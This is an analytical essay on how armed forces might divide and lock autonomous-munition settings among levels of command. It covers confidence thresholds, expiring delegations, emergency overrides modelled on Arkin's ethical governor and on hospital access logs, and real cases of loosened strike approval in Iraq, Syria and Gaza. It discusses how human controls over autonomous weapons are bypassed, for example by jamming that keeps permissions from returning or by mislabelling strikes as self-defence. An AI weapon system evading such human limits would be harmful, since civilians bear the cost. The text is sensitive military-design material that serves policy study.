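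Countries will continue drafting rules on autonomous weapons until 2028, and the expert group will recommend whether the result should be legally binding, the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) described the same decision more hopefully, as opening a path to an agreement. For at least the next two years, armed forces that want to divide the settings among levels of command will have to do so under their own rules.

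### An example for the battalion's munitions

The table below is an invented example for the battalion in the opening case. It assumes a war between regular armies on farmland with a few villages. An echelon allowed to widen a setting must stay within the limits set by the echelons above it.

| Setting | Lowest echelon that may widen it | Lowest echelon that may narrow it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
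| Minimum distance from the battalion's own soldiers | Battalion | Battalion | The battalion knows where they are and bears the risk |
| Search time after launch | Brigade | Battalion | The brigade's helicopters need the airspace |
| Response to a lost radio link | Brigade chooses | Battalion may object | No response is clearly the strictest |
| Attack area | Division | Battalion | Neighbouring units and unchecked villages |
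| Strikes before a person must renew permission | Division | Battalion | One mistake could otherwise repeat itself |
| Target types, from the tested list | Division | Battalion | Civilian traffic varies across the area |
| Confidence needed to attack | Division | Battalion | People outside the battalion bear most of the errors |
| Strikes without human approval | Corps | Battalion | Nobody checks the target after launch |
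| Confidence that an object is a bus, at which the munition breaks off | Combatant command | Battalion | Civilians bear the whole cost of a mistake |
| Closed strip along the allied border | Defence minister | Battalion | The government has made a promise |

"Widening" a setting means making the weapon more permissive. The battalion would widen the first setting by shortening the distance, and the combatant command would widen the bus setting by raising the threshold. Target types outside the tested list are omitted because no field commander could add them.

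The battalion can make its munitions more cautious in almost every way, but on its own it can make them less cautious only near its own soldiers. Deveraux might well find this too restrictive. The division could delegate part of a range, for example by letting the battalion allow up to six strikes before a person has to renew permission, while keeping the decision on larger numbers for itself.

A single row can also cover limits set for different reasons. If part of the square's eastern edge protects a patrol that belongs to another battalion in the same brigade, the brigade can ask about the patrol and decide whether to change that stretch. If the edge is there because nobody has checked a village, the decision belongs to the division, and if it is there because of a promise to an ally, the decision belongs to the minister. Where a staff officer just picked a round number, the division could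 leave that stretch to the battalion. The software would have to store a reason and an owner for each stretch, so the operator would also know whom to call.

The table would have to change for a different war. In an empty desert, the brigade could probably control the whole attack area. In a city, the corps might require human approval for every strike, and several of the other settings would then matter less because a person would look at each target.

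### The confidence threshold

The hardest entry in the table is the confidence that the munition needs before it attacks. In an invented example, munitions examine 1,000 objects, of which 50 are real targets. A strict threshold lets them attack 80 per cent of the targets and, by mistake, 0.4 per cent of the other objects. A looser threshold raises these rates to 95 per cent and 2 per cent.

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
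|---|---|---|
| Targets attacked, out of 50 | 40 | about 48 |
| Other objects attacked, out of 950 | about 4 | 19 |
| Share of attacks aimed at real targets | 91% | 71% |

The looser threshold adds between seven and eight targets and about fifteen wrongful attacks, or about two for each extra target. An officer who sees only that the munitions will find 95 per cent of targets instead of 80 could easily overlook this.

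The result also depends on how common targets are. If *b* is the share of objects that are targets, *h* the share of targets attacked and *f* the share of other objects attacked, the share of attacks aimed at real targets is:

*P* = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

With only 5 targets among the 1,000 objects, the strict threshold leads to about 4 attacks on targets and 4 on other things, and the looser one to about 5 and 20. With 500 targets, the looser threshold leads to 475 attacks on targets and 10 on other things. A setting that is reasonable near an armoured column can therefore be reckless near a market. This supports the argument in the American Mind essay that permissions should depend on the surroundings. It also means that enlarging the square to include a village makes the threshold less safe, even if the threshold itself stays the same.

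The battalion has only twelve munitions, which usually favours the strict threshold. If the munitions have time to search until all twelve have attacked something, then under the strict threshold an average of eleven would attack targets and one would attack something else. Under the looser threshold, an average of between eight and nine would attack targets and the rest would attack other objects, perhaps with people inside. In that case, the strict threshold is better for both the battalion and the villagers.

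A missile attack changes this because the battalion runs out of time before it runs out of munitions. Suppose the division has put missile launchers on the target list, and five of 100 objects are launchers firing at the battalion. The munitions can examine all 100 objects before the next salvo. The strict threshold leaves an average of one launcher in action and causes an average of 0.4 wrongful attacks. The looser threshold leaves an average of 0.25 launchers in action but causes an average of 1.9 wrongful attacks.

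If a surviving launcher would kill ten people and a wrongful attack would kill two, about eleven people would die on average under the strict threshold and about six under the looser one, so the battalion would be right to want the looser one. If each wrongful attack instead hit a minibus carrying ten people, about fourteen would die under the strict threshold and about twenty-two under the looser one, and the battalion would be wrong. In this example, the looser threshold saves lives only if a surviving launcher kills more than about twice as many people as a wrongful attack does.

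This sum counts soldiers and civilians equally, but the law of armed conflict treats them differently. It bans attacks with excessive civilian harm even if total deaths would fall. Still, the strict threshold is not necessarily safer. In its directive, the Department of Defense similarly does not take minimising failures to mean never engaging targets.

Neither the battalion nor the division has all the information it needs to choose. The battalion knows at once that missiles are landing on it, while the division is more likely to know whether any of the objects around the launchers are minibuses. The battalion may also give too little weight to the civilians a mistaken strike would kill, because its own soldiers die if a launcher survives, and a division headquarters 40 kilometres away may give too little weight to those soldiers.

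The division should probably keep control of the threshold but approve both a strict and a looser value beforehand. The battalion could switch to the looser value only while under missile attack and only in parts of the area away from the villages. After 30 minutes, say, the threshold would return to the strict value unless the battalion renewed the change.

Two fixed values are also easier to test than a slider with a hundred positions. To be 95 per cent confident that the munition wrongly attacks fewer than 0.4 per cent of other objects, testers would need to show it about 750 of them and see it attack none. They would need separate evidence for the looser value, and would have to repeat much of the work for a different landscape or season.

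## What happens when a unit cannot wait for permission?

A strict lock works badly when a unit under attack needs a setting changed within a minute, or when a unit has lost contact with its headquarters and has nobody to ask.

### A unit under attack

US units may defend themselves without a superior's approval, but the public parts of the rules do not mention locked settings. The Department of Defense instruction permits "all necessary means available" in self-defence. Perhaps a munition that cannot cross the eastern edge is not available beyond it, like a tank that the army never issued. But the munition is on the battalion's own launcher, so a lawyer could also argue that whoever locked it has limited the unit's right to defend itself.

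The right extends beyond the unit's own position to defending other US forces nearby and pursuing attackers for as long as they continue to attack or threaten to. Suppose that, in the invented case, the tank beyond the eastern edge fires on the battalion and then drives off, still shooting. The soldiers are allowed to pursue it, but the munitions can be used against it only if somebody moves the edge, perhaps more than once.

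A soldier who returns fire aims at the tank that is shooting, but a munition given a larger area to search may attack any armoured vehicle there, including a broken-down one whose crew wants to surrender. Unlocking a weapon for self-defence should therefore permit only narrow settings. The American limits on the duration and scope of force in self-defence translate fairly well into such settings: a circle a few hundred metres wide around the attacker, one or two strikes, and a ten-minute time limit.

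The software cannot determine whether the battalion is acting in self-defence, because that depends on everything its people know at the time. A button marked "under attack" would open the lock whenever an operator pressed it, whether or not the battalion was acting in self-defence. Corn complains that American rules have blurred the line between self-defence and attack, and his complaint would apply to the button too.

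The munition has no right of self-defence. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that a robot can and should value civilian lives above its own existence, though it might still act to defend soldiers. A munition that comes under anti-aircraft fire is therefore not entitled to a wider area.

### A unit or a weapon out of contact

If the link between the battalion and the division fails, the battalion is still technically able to loosen the munitions' setting but lacks permission to do so. If the link between the battalion and a munition in flight fails, nobody of any rank can change that munition's settings, and it keeps the values it last received.

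Some drones may already fly without any link to their operators. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a report that Ukrainian forces tested drones with a "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, and that the drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. According to SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control*, the operators had no connection to the drones and could not see their video. Crews later sent human-operated drones to check the results, and investigators attributed a couple of dead soldiers and a truck to the test, although no footage showed the strikes. If the report is right, every limit on those drones had to be set before launch.

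Headquarters can also decide in advance what steps an officer should take when they cannot reach it, and leave the remaining decisions to that officer. The Department of Defense instruction has an appendix on defending Americans and their property at sea, for emergencies when there is too little time to reach higher authority or communications are impaired. Officials blacked out much of it, but some of the steps are public. The unit commander determines whether there is hostile intent, establishes the exact location of the incident and what lawful authority a foreign state may have there, and tries to ask the foreign forces why they are acting. Commanders who use force must report it as soon as practicable.

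### Four possible answers

A designer could build any of four responses into a weapon's software, or combine them.

| Answer | What happens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse and stop | The weapon does not attack without a valid permission | Soldiers die while a usable weapon does nothing |
| Fall back to a narrower preset | The weapon keeps operating under tighter limits | The target lies outside those limits |
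| Use an expiring delegation | The unit may loosen a setting within agreed bounds until a set time | The situation changes, or the time runs out too soon |
| Allow an emergency override | The unit exceeds its permissions at once and answers for it later | People use it routinely or wrongly |

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in June 2026, proposed that a system should hold for a limited time before a high-stakes action and abort if no authorisation arrives. Otherwise, Oktenli argues, a fast weapon will often finish before its supervisor can react, and the commander will be responsible for the consequences of a decision that nobody made. The mechanism would sit outside the AI system, so that an enemy who deceived the AI could not also persuade it to ignore its limits. Low-stakes and reversible actions, such as moving to a new position,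 would not need the same authorisation.

Waiting for approval suits a munition that has found a doubtful target near a village. It works poorly for a battalion under missile fire, and an enemy who can block the radio link can keep the approval from arriving.

A munition that loses its link can switch to a narrower preset, so the unit keeps some use of it. A munition that could attack any armoured vehicle might then attack only tanks, and only near the middle of its square. This helps when the munition is out of contact, but it further restricts a unit that needs more freedom than before.

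An expiring delegation can give that freedom. It is much like the advance control directives that Devitt intended for actions too fast for people to follow or too slow for anyone to stay alert. But somebody has to foresee the need. Only an override deals with situations that no headquarters foresaw, and it depends most on the judgment of frightened people with little time.

### An expiring delegation, minute by minute

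In this invented timeline, the division lets the battalion move the eastern edge outwards by up to 500 metres if the battalion has been out of contact for ten minutes. This permission ends at 11:00. The brigade has entered the same delegation because its own limit would otherwise prevent the move. The battalion can communicate with its munitions throughout.

| Time | What happens | Eastern edge |
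|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The division and the brigade enter the delegation | Original line |
| 09:40 | The battalion loses contact with both headquarters | Original line |
| 09:50 | The delegation becomes usable | Original line |
| 09:56 | A drone finds a tank 300 metres out; the battalion checks for civilians and moves the edge | 400 metres out |
| 10:04 | A munition destroys the tank | 400 metres out |
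| 10:20 | The link returns for 20 seconds, and the division cancels the delegation north of a stream because a patrol will cross there | Original line in the north, 400 metres out in the south |
| 10:50 | The battalion launches a munition that can search for 30 minutes | Unchanged |
| 11:00 | The delegation expires | Original line |
| 11:25 | The link returns and the battalion sends its records | Original line |

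The 20 seconds at 10:20 are enough only if the software sends restrictions first. Otherwise, a routine supply report at the front of the queue could have used up all 20 seconds and left the patrol's ground open to attack.

The munition launched at 10:50 poses a different danger, because it can attack beyond the original line until 11:20 if the software checks the delegation only at launch. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes the same problem in automated trading. A program approves an order under version 41 of its permissions and queues it. Before the order goes out, new evidence lowers the trading limit and the permissions move to version 42. A gateway at the last step should reject the old order and require a fresh approval. Shajari tested such a gateway with a simulated broker. The equivalent for the munition is to carry the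 expiry time on board and check it just before the dive, using a clock that does not depend on satellite signals.

At 11:05 the battalion might see three more tanks beyond the line and be unable to send its munitions after them. A longer delegation would have allowed it to, but would also have relied on older information. Suppose that outages last 40 minutes on average and that the link has the same chance of coming back in each minute of an outage. The chance that an outage lasts longer than *t* minutes is then *e*^(−*t*/40). Suppose also that friendly troops enter the strip without the battalion's knowledge about once every eight hours, so the chance that they do so within *t* minutes is 1 − *e*^(−*t*/480).

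| Time left when the link fails | Chance that the outage lasts longer | Chance that friendly troops enter the strip in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 37% | 8% |
| 80 minutes | 14% | 15% |
| 160 minutes | 2% | 28% |

In the timeline, 80 minutes remained. The right length depends on how bad each outcome would be, and a division that expected several patrols that morning should have chosen a shorter period.

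The delegation also creates an awkward incentive, because the battalion gains authority when it loses contact. An operator who wants to move the edge could switch off the radio and wait ten minutes. The division could reduce the temptation by letting the battalion use the delegation whether or not the link works and asking it to call first when it can, but the division would then have to trust the battalion to call.

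### Lose permissions quickly, regain them slowly

Oktenli's August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute is about the evidence on which a weapon's permissions depend. In its example, a loitering munition is working inside an approved area when its datalink drops, satellite navigation becomes unreliable and smoke hides part of the view. The munition correctly gives up its widest permission to attack. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, a single clean position update can then restore that permission in full.

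A weapon whose evidence keeps crossing a threshold could switch back and forth between permissions, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". Heating engineers prevent the same problem with hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching on and off. A thermostat might start the heating at 19 degrees and stop it only at 21. Oktenli's rule for weapons is that permissions should "contract immediately, but recover deliberately".

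The recovery process has four parts:

1. Before the weapon enters service, its designers state what must be true for each kind of action, from navigating to attacking.
2. A mandatory condition that fails removes the permission at once. The permission returns only after good evidence has lasted for some time, independent evidence confirms it, an operator gives fresh input, or some combination of these.
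3. The recovered permission stays tied to the evidence that earned it. If the target track or the software version changes before the strike, the weapon has to qualify again.
4. Testers attack the recovery process itself, for example with pulses of jamming, to see whether permissions return too early.

Oktenli does not give one waiting time for all weapons. A short-range defensive system facing a mass attack needs a different rule from a munition operating near civilians.

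One objection is that an enemy who knows the weapon loses authority when jammed will jam continuously and create a sanctuary. Oktenli replies that the enemy is already jamming, and that leaving the weapon with full authority doesn't defeat the jamming but only "converts uncertainty into permission". Designers should instead choose a minimum set of useful functions for the weapon to keep in bad conditions. It might lose permission to attack but still navigate, follow a target or relay data, or it might keep permission to attack some types of target if several independent onboard sensors agree.

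The reply is right about the danger of ignoring bad evidence, but slow recovery makes the objection stronger than Oktenli allows. If a munition needs 30 seconds of clean signals to regain permission, an enemy who jams for one second in every 30 can keep it from ever attacking. With instant recovery, the same jamming would block it for only a thirtieth of the time. Oktenli argues for slow recovery on the grounds that intermittent jamming can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming, but those advantages also give an enemy a reason to exploit slow recovery.

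Much therefore depends on how useful the minimum is. When the battalion's munition loses satellite navigation, it could keep attacking targets far enough inside the square that even its worst likely position error would not take it over an edge. Suppose that error grows by 100 metres a minute. After five minutes, the munition must stay 500 metres inside every edge, which leaves 16 of the 25 square kilometres. After ten minutes 9 are left, and after 25 minutes none. Enemy units near the edges are safe from the munition first, but a tank in the middle remains at risk for most of a 30-minute flight. Oktenli reports no trials of the recovery rule, so it is unknown how many targets the munition would miss because of it.

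The rule also works against a unit under attack, because an attacker will often jam and fire at the same time. The munitions would lose permissions when the battalion most wanted to use them. A delegation does not solve this, since it can widen the permitted area but does not improve the munition's estimate of its position.

### The override in Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a program for armed robots called an ethical governor. It sits between the robot's control system and its weapons, and blocks any attack that the mission does not require or that would break a rule drawn from the law of war or the rules of engagement. Arkin and colleagues then considered what should happen when people disagree with the program's decision.

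Anyone at the operator's console can stop the robot from firing, immediately and without a second opinion. Arkin described this to Communications of the ACM as "a big red button". Making the robot fire when the governor has refused is much harder:

1. The screen shows each rule that the attack would break, with an explanation and any relevant expert opinion.
2. The operator acknowledges each violation separately.
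3. Two people give coded authorisation, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior.
4. The system records the override and immediately notifies higher authorities. Arkin and colleagues also want the message to go to legal counsel in the US military and to international authorities.

The two authorisations must be separate messages in the right order, and neither may come from the robot's own launching platform. Arkin and colleagues no longer regard the robot as autonomous after an override, but as an extension of the soldiers who control it and who accept full responsibility for what it does. Even so, the report generally recommends against the override and suggests it may be wise to leave it out, so that the system can err only by not firing.

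The second key, held by the operator's immediate superior, protects against one rash or mistaken operator. It gives less protection to the commander who set the limit, because the superior probably belongs to the same unit as the operator and wants the same target. If the division held the second key, the division would be better protected, but a battalion that had lost contact could not use the override. An override that needed approval from the echelon that locked the setting would be an ordinary request for permission, so an emergency override has to work without that approval.

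Arkin and colleagues use the same procedure to override legal prohibitions and the commander's own limits. They justify it with the philosopher Michael Walzer's argument that leaders might break the laws of war in the face of an "imminent catastrophe". An override for the battalion's munitions could be much narrower, opening the eastern edge, which the division drew for its own reasons, while leaving protected sites closed to everybody.

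The override also has a weakness. The operator's command reverses the governor's decision, whether that decision is to permit an attack or to refuse it. Suppose an operator stops an attack and leaves the command switched on. The target then drives up to a hospital, and the governor withdraws its own permission. Taken literally, the rule now reverses that refusal and permits the robot to fire. The program could prevent this by demanding two new authorisations every time the governor's decision changed. It would be simpler to have one command that can only stop an attack and another that can only permit one.

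Arkin's team built part of the advisory program and tried it in two scenarios based on real events, with an experimenter playing an inexperienced user. The trial checked whether the program explained a mission's obligations and prohibitions beforehand. It did not show how people under fire would use the override.

### What hospitals found

Hospitals have long used overrides. Their record systems assign access by role to protect patients' privacy, but a doctor who cannot open an unconscious patient's record may give the wrong drug. Many systems therefore let staff open a locked record by stating a reason, and log the access for later review.

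*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the logs of a hospital that relied heavily on this method. Staff used it so often that the researchers did not consider it an exception. The log was too large to check for misuse, and many of the recorded reasons were standard phrases or contained little useful information. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which about 45 per cent of users had authorised themselves and opened about half of 100,000 patient records this way.

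A later study by Rostad counted emergencies separately from other exceptions. Hystad (2014) summarises its results in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records. In one month, staff at eight hospitals used a general exception 54,096 times, for 17 per cent of all record openings, and the emergency exception only 67 times. Nearly all the exceptions were for ordinary work that the access rules had not anticipated, such as answering a question from a patient's relative or passing information to another hospital. Rostad recommended adding standard categories for such tasks. Similarly, if a battalion had to override the same edge every week, the division should probably move the edge or grant a standing delegation.

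Later review caught little misuse. At another hospital, a third of the heaviest users of the exception recorded a reason without consciously choosing it. A pilot project in Oslo used software to search 7.3 million occasions when someone opened a record for suspicious patterns, and passed 29 cases to managers. Yet in two surveys, between 13.6 and 17.6 per cent of users admitted reading confidential information without a professional reason. Hystad thought the gap between the survey results and the 29 cases needed investigation.

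Logging can also discourage people who have a good reason to act. In one of the surveys, 5.1 per cent said they had at least once avoided reading something they should have read because the system would record it. A lieutenant who expects an investigation after every override might hesitate during a missile attack, so reviewers must be able to find that an override was right.

Infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's bloodstream, have soft limits that staff can override and hard limits that they cannot. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* explains that a nurse can confirm a dose above a soft limit and continue, but at a hard limit must enter another dose or stop using the safety software.

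*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* analysed more than 370,000 infusion starts in an intensive care unit for newborn babies between 2014 and 2016. Staff overrode 79 per cent of the alerts at soft maximum limits, but reprogrammed or cancelled 2,093 infusions after such alerts. The hard limits stopped 160 attempts, some of them at 7 to 29 times the maximum dose. The pump records do not show how many overrides were mistakes, since some babies may have needed the higher dose. But the hard limits clearly caught errors that could have been fatal, while interrupting about one infusion in 2,300.

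Staff could avoid even hard limits by bypassing the drug library, where the limits were stored. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* reports that some departments did this 34 per cent of the time. In six intensive care units where pharmacists and nurses could see bypasses as they happened, staff used the library every time. The hospital also changed some limits that staff considered too restrictive.

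The distinction between soft and hard limits also suits the battalion's munitions. The division could make the edge near its own patrol a soft limit, which the battalion may cross in an emergency, and make the village and the allied border hard limits. It should also expect people to work around any limit that regularly stops them from doing their job. The evidence from hospitals is weaker on whether soldiers would override limits wisely.

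A nurse can watch the baby and stop the pump, but nobody can undo a strike. The hospital's override usually helps the patient whose privacy it invades, whereas the battalion's override protects its own soldiers and puts other people at risk. Hystad reports Rostad's observation that most safety-critical systems refuse access in case of doubt, while health care allows it. Allowing access makes sense when a refusal is the greater danger to the patient, but that gives little support for attacking a doubtful object beside a farm. Hospitals also have no enemy who deliberately creates emergencies, while an enemy might use a few decoy missiles to trick a battalion into unlocking its restricted settings.

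Overrides could be easier to review in a battalion than in a hospital because there would be fewer cases. Staff at one Oslo hospital opened records more than a million times in October 2010, but a battalion with twelve munitions can make at most twelve strikes before it needs more, so an officer at division could examine every override within a day. A hospital can usually establish whether a patient was on the ward, though, while the officer might have little evidence of what a munition attacked. The best evidence may be a few seconds of video that never reached the battalion.

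## Why are locks opened during operations, and what follows?

An emergency override lets a unit exceed a limit once. Commanders can also remove the limit itself, and they often do so because asking permission takes too long. Even a headquarters that judges every request well can answer after the target has gone.

### A queue for permission

The following model uses invented numbers for illustration. One approval cell at division handles every request to change a munition's settings, one at a time and in order of arrival. A request takes 5 minutes on average, so the cell could handle 12 an hour working without pause. Requests arrive at random, and some take much longer than others.

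Queueing theorists call this an M/M/1 queue. If λ requests arrive each hour and the cell can handle μ, the mean time from request to answer, in hours, is:

*W* = 1 / (μ − λ)

The chance that an answer takes longer than *t* hours is *e*^(−*t*/*W*). Suppose each target stays in view for 10 minutes after the unit asks.

| Requests per hour | Mean wait, including handling | Answers that come too late | Useful answers per hour |
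|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes | 37% | 3.8 |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 72% | 2.8 |
| 11 | 60 minutes | 85% | 1.7 |

At 6 requests an hour, the cell is idle half the time, yet more than a third of its answers come too late. When requests rise from 6 to 11 an hour, the number of useful answers falls by more than half, because the officers spend most of their time on targets that have already left. Heavy fighting produces more requests, so waits are longest when delays matter most.

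The division could shorten the queue in three ways. A second team would cut the mean wait at 10 requests an hour from 30 minutes to 6, and the share of late answers from 72 per cent to 19 per cent. If battalions decided four of those ten requests themselves, the other six would wait 10 minutes on average. If the officers hurried and spent 2 minutes on each request, the mean wait would be just over 3 minutes, even at 11 requests an hour. A second team needs trained officers, who are scarce, while delegating or hurrying has no immediate drawback for the division.

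Real approvals can be far slower. In the battle for Mosul, which Iraqi forces retook from Islamic State in July 2017, a planned strike could take six to eight weeks to approve, according to the Mosul Study Group's *What the Battle for Mosul Teaches the Force*, a US Army report. Urgent strikes followed a quicker route, but an Iraqi unit still had to ask its American adviser, who passed the request to a strike cell, a command post that coordinated air and artillery fire. The cell checked the target, estimated the harm to civilians, took legal advice and chose a weapon. An officer of at least colonel's rank then decided, though special operations forces could delegate this to a lieutenant colonel. Iraqi officers also had to agree.

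Besides the queues, another problem was that approving officers sometimes doubted what soldiers at the front could see for themselves, because the officers' imagery was several days old and a building could become rubble within hours. The planned route was also too slow for the battle, so most strikes used the urgent one. The Mosul Study Group thought this reliance may have made strikes less effective and used up more munitions.

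### The war against Islamic State

In autumn 2015, the Pentagon let Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, who was running the war against ISIS from Iraq, approve more of the strikes that might kill civilians. Central Command in Florida had previously decided on the riskier ones. Six defence officials described the change anonymously in Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016). In several areas, commanders could accept up to ten civilian casualties if the target was valuable enough. An area might be as small as a city block, and the permission might last only hours. The riskiest strikes still needed White House approval.

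The Pentagon confirmed the delegation the next day but disputed its effect on civilians. Vanden Brook's *Pentagon acknowledges riskier airstrikes, more civilian casualties* quotes a spokesman in Baghdad who said the delegation had not led to more civilian casualties, and another who said the standards for protecting civilians had not changed. Commanders had wanted the authority because a leader or a store of cash could disappear while they waited for Central Command's approval.

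The coalition delegated more authority during the battle for Mosul. On 26 December 2016, its commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, issued a directive that sent more advisers to the front and let some of them call in strikes without going through a strike cell. One of the advisers, Lieutenant Colonel James Browning, said in Military Times' *U.S. changes rules of engagement for Mosul fight in Iraq* (2017) that such requests used to go through "a whole bureaucracy and through Baghdad". Iraqi forces then advanced faster, and their casualties were relatively low in the first days of the attack on western Mosul. The directive also put advisers beside the Iraqi commanders, so better information may have helped as much as quicker approval.

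Civilian deaths were rising too. Coalition aircraft released more than 7,000 weapons in January and February 2017, more than in any previous two months of the campaign. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that by the end of March the coalition had acknowledged 220 civilian casualties since 2014, while the monitoring group Airwars put the number of deaths at 2,700. Human Rights Watch suggested that the wider authority to call in strikes could explain the increase.

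Townsend rejected this, telling reporters that the changes were "relatively minor adjustments" and had not caused the deaths, according to The Washington Times (2017). He accepted, though, that US aircraft probably had a role in an incident in western Mosul that killed an estimated 150 or more people. Officials also disagreed about whether the rules had changed. Business Insider's *The Pentagon says its rules of engagement haven't changed* reports that a Pentagon spokesman said nobody had loosened them, while the coalition's spokesman confirmed an adjustment.

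A Pentagon review of the years 2015 to 2017 supported Townsend, concluding that delegation was not a major factor in the rise in casualties, according to The Soufan Center's *Civilian Casualties and the Struggle for Transparency*. But two members of the review team warned that it had probably missed many mistakes. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Pentagon; Review of Civilian Casualties resulting from United States operations* explains that the reviewers relied on interviews, and that soldiers who mistake a civilian for a fighter generally don't find out, so the strike is recorded as a success.

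The effect of delegation is hard to isolate because the fighting moved into a crowded city over the same period. Delegation could also have raised the number of deaths without making any strike more careless. If quicker approval allows twice as many strikes and each carries the same risk, about twice as many civilians will die. Whether that counts as a result of the delegation depends on whether the extra strikes were worth making, which a casualty count cannot show.

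### Talon Anvil

Talon Anvil was a secret American strike cell of about 20 people, mostly soldiers from the Army's Delta Force, that chose targets in the war against Islamic State. The New York Times reported on it in December 2021, and Dave Philipps, one of the reporters, described its methods in Fresh Air's *Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria*. He said the cell launched perhaps 80 or 90 per cent of the strikes, though he had no exact figure.

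Normally, the cell had to watch a target for some time to check for civilians and evidence of enemy activity. A commander with authority over strikes then decided, often with a lawyer nearby. Self-defence strikes could skip these steps, since troops under attack may have only seconds. According to Philipps, the cell thought the commander refused or delayed too many requests, so it began to describe the vast majority of its strikes as self-defence, including some on targets far behind the front.

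Speed was not always necessary. Before dawn one day in March 2017, the cell ordered a 500-pound bomb dropped on a building in the Syrian farming village of Karama, which it believed was an enemy command centre. The drone team saw no movement, detected no enemy radios or phones, and wanted to watch for a few more hours. The ground attack was still a week away, but the cell had said it wanted to use up all the drones' weapons that day. After the strike, the team counted more than two dozen people dead or seriously injured, many of them women and children. Central Command told the reporters that no such incident had occurred.

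Larry Lewis, a civilian casualty expert who worked on the Pentagon's review, found that the proportion of civilian casualties rose every year that Talon Anvil operated in Syria. It reached about ten times the rate of similar operations in Afghanistan.

Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force master sergeant who directed strikes, disputes the newspaper's account in the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022). He argues that every cell worked under a senior commander, and that deliberate approval, which can take weeks, was never meant for troops in a fight. The American self-defence rules set no maximum distance from the front. Gun trucks driving towards friendly troops may be a threat while still miles away.

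Bryant is right that distance alone does not prove a false label. But he also gives the example of an enemy commander who has organised attacks before and is now coordinating more. If that commander counts as a threat, so could many of the people an army would want to attack. The cell might then have broken no rule in most of its strikes and still have avoided most of the approvals that senior commanders thought they had reserved for themselves. Bryant also argues from general rules and hypothetical targets, so he does not answer the reports about particular strikes, such as the one in Karama.

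### Gaza from October 2023

Immediately after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli military let mid-ranking officers strike a wide range of targets even if up to 20 civilians might die. The New York Times reported this in December 2024 after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, and GMA News' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza assault* summarises its findings. The order allowed the military to attack an ordinary fighter at home among relatives and neighbours, instead of waiting until he was alone outside. On a few occasions the high command approved strikes that it knew might kill as many as 100 civilians.

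The military also removed a limit on how many civilians all its strikes together could endanger in one day. This may have mattered as much as the limit for each strike. With a limit of 20 per strike and none per day, 50 strikes could put 1,000 civilians at risk without breaking the rules.

From November 2023 the military tightened the rules, but they remained far looser than before the war. It acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after 7 October and said that its methods had consistently followed the law. The order's separate effect is uncertain because the number of strikes also rose sharply. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* reports that Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period anywhere.

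| Campaign | Civilians whom commanders could reportedly put at risk in one strike |
|---|---|
| Iraq, from 2007 | As many as 26 for some targets |
| Afghanistan, 2010 | 9 |
| Iraq and Syria, 2016 | Up to 10 in several areas |
| Gaza, from 7 October 2023 | Up to 20 |
| Gaza, low-level targets, from November 2023 | Half the earlier number |

The American figures come from the officials and a retired officer whom Military Times interviewed. They are hard to compare because some officials meant deaths and others meant deaths and injuries. Staying within one of these figures does not make a strike lawful.

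How well a threshold works also depends on how accurately someone estimates the harm. The Israeli military often used a crude statistical model, based largely on mobile phone use, when it could have watched the building. If the model's estimate is 15 people and 40 are inside, even software that perfectly enforced a threshold of 20 would allow the strike.

### Loosening in 2025, tightening in 2026

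In February 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a directive that gave commanders more freedom to order airstrikes and raids outside conventional battlefields and widened the range of people they could target, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. Senior officers no longer needed White House approval to attack members of groups the government had already designated as terrorists. A defence official quoted in Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* said the earlier system was too slow for targets that soon disappear. Hegseth spoke of "pushing authority down" and "untying the hands of warfighters" in remarks published by the US Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing.

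Other safeguards were removed at about the same time. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reported that in 2025 the administration ended a programme for reducing civilian harm, which had called for maps of where civilians were and deeper analysis of risks before an attack. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reported that the Pentagon had also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. A lower commander who gains the authority to strike may therefore have less help in judging the risk than the higher commander had.

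The Pentagon has acknowledged that US operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, not counting its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). Zahn, in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (2026), argues that dozens of other victims are still unaccounted for. The total covers all other US operations that year, so it does not show how many people died because of the directive.

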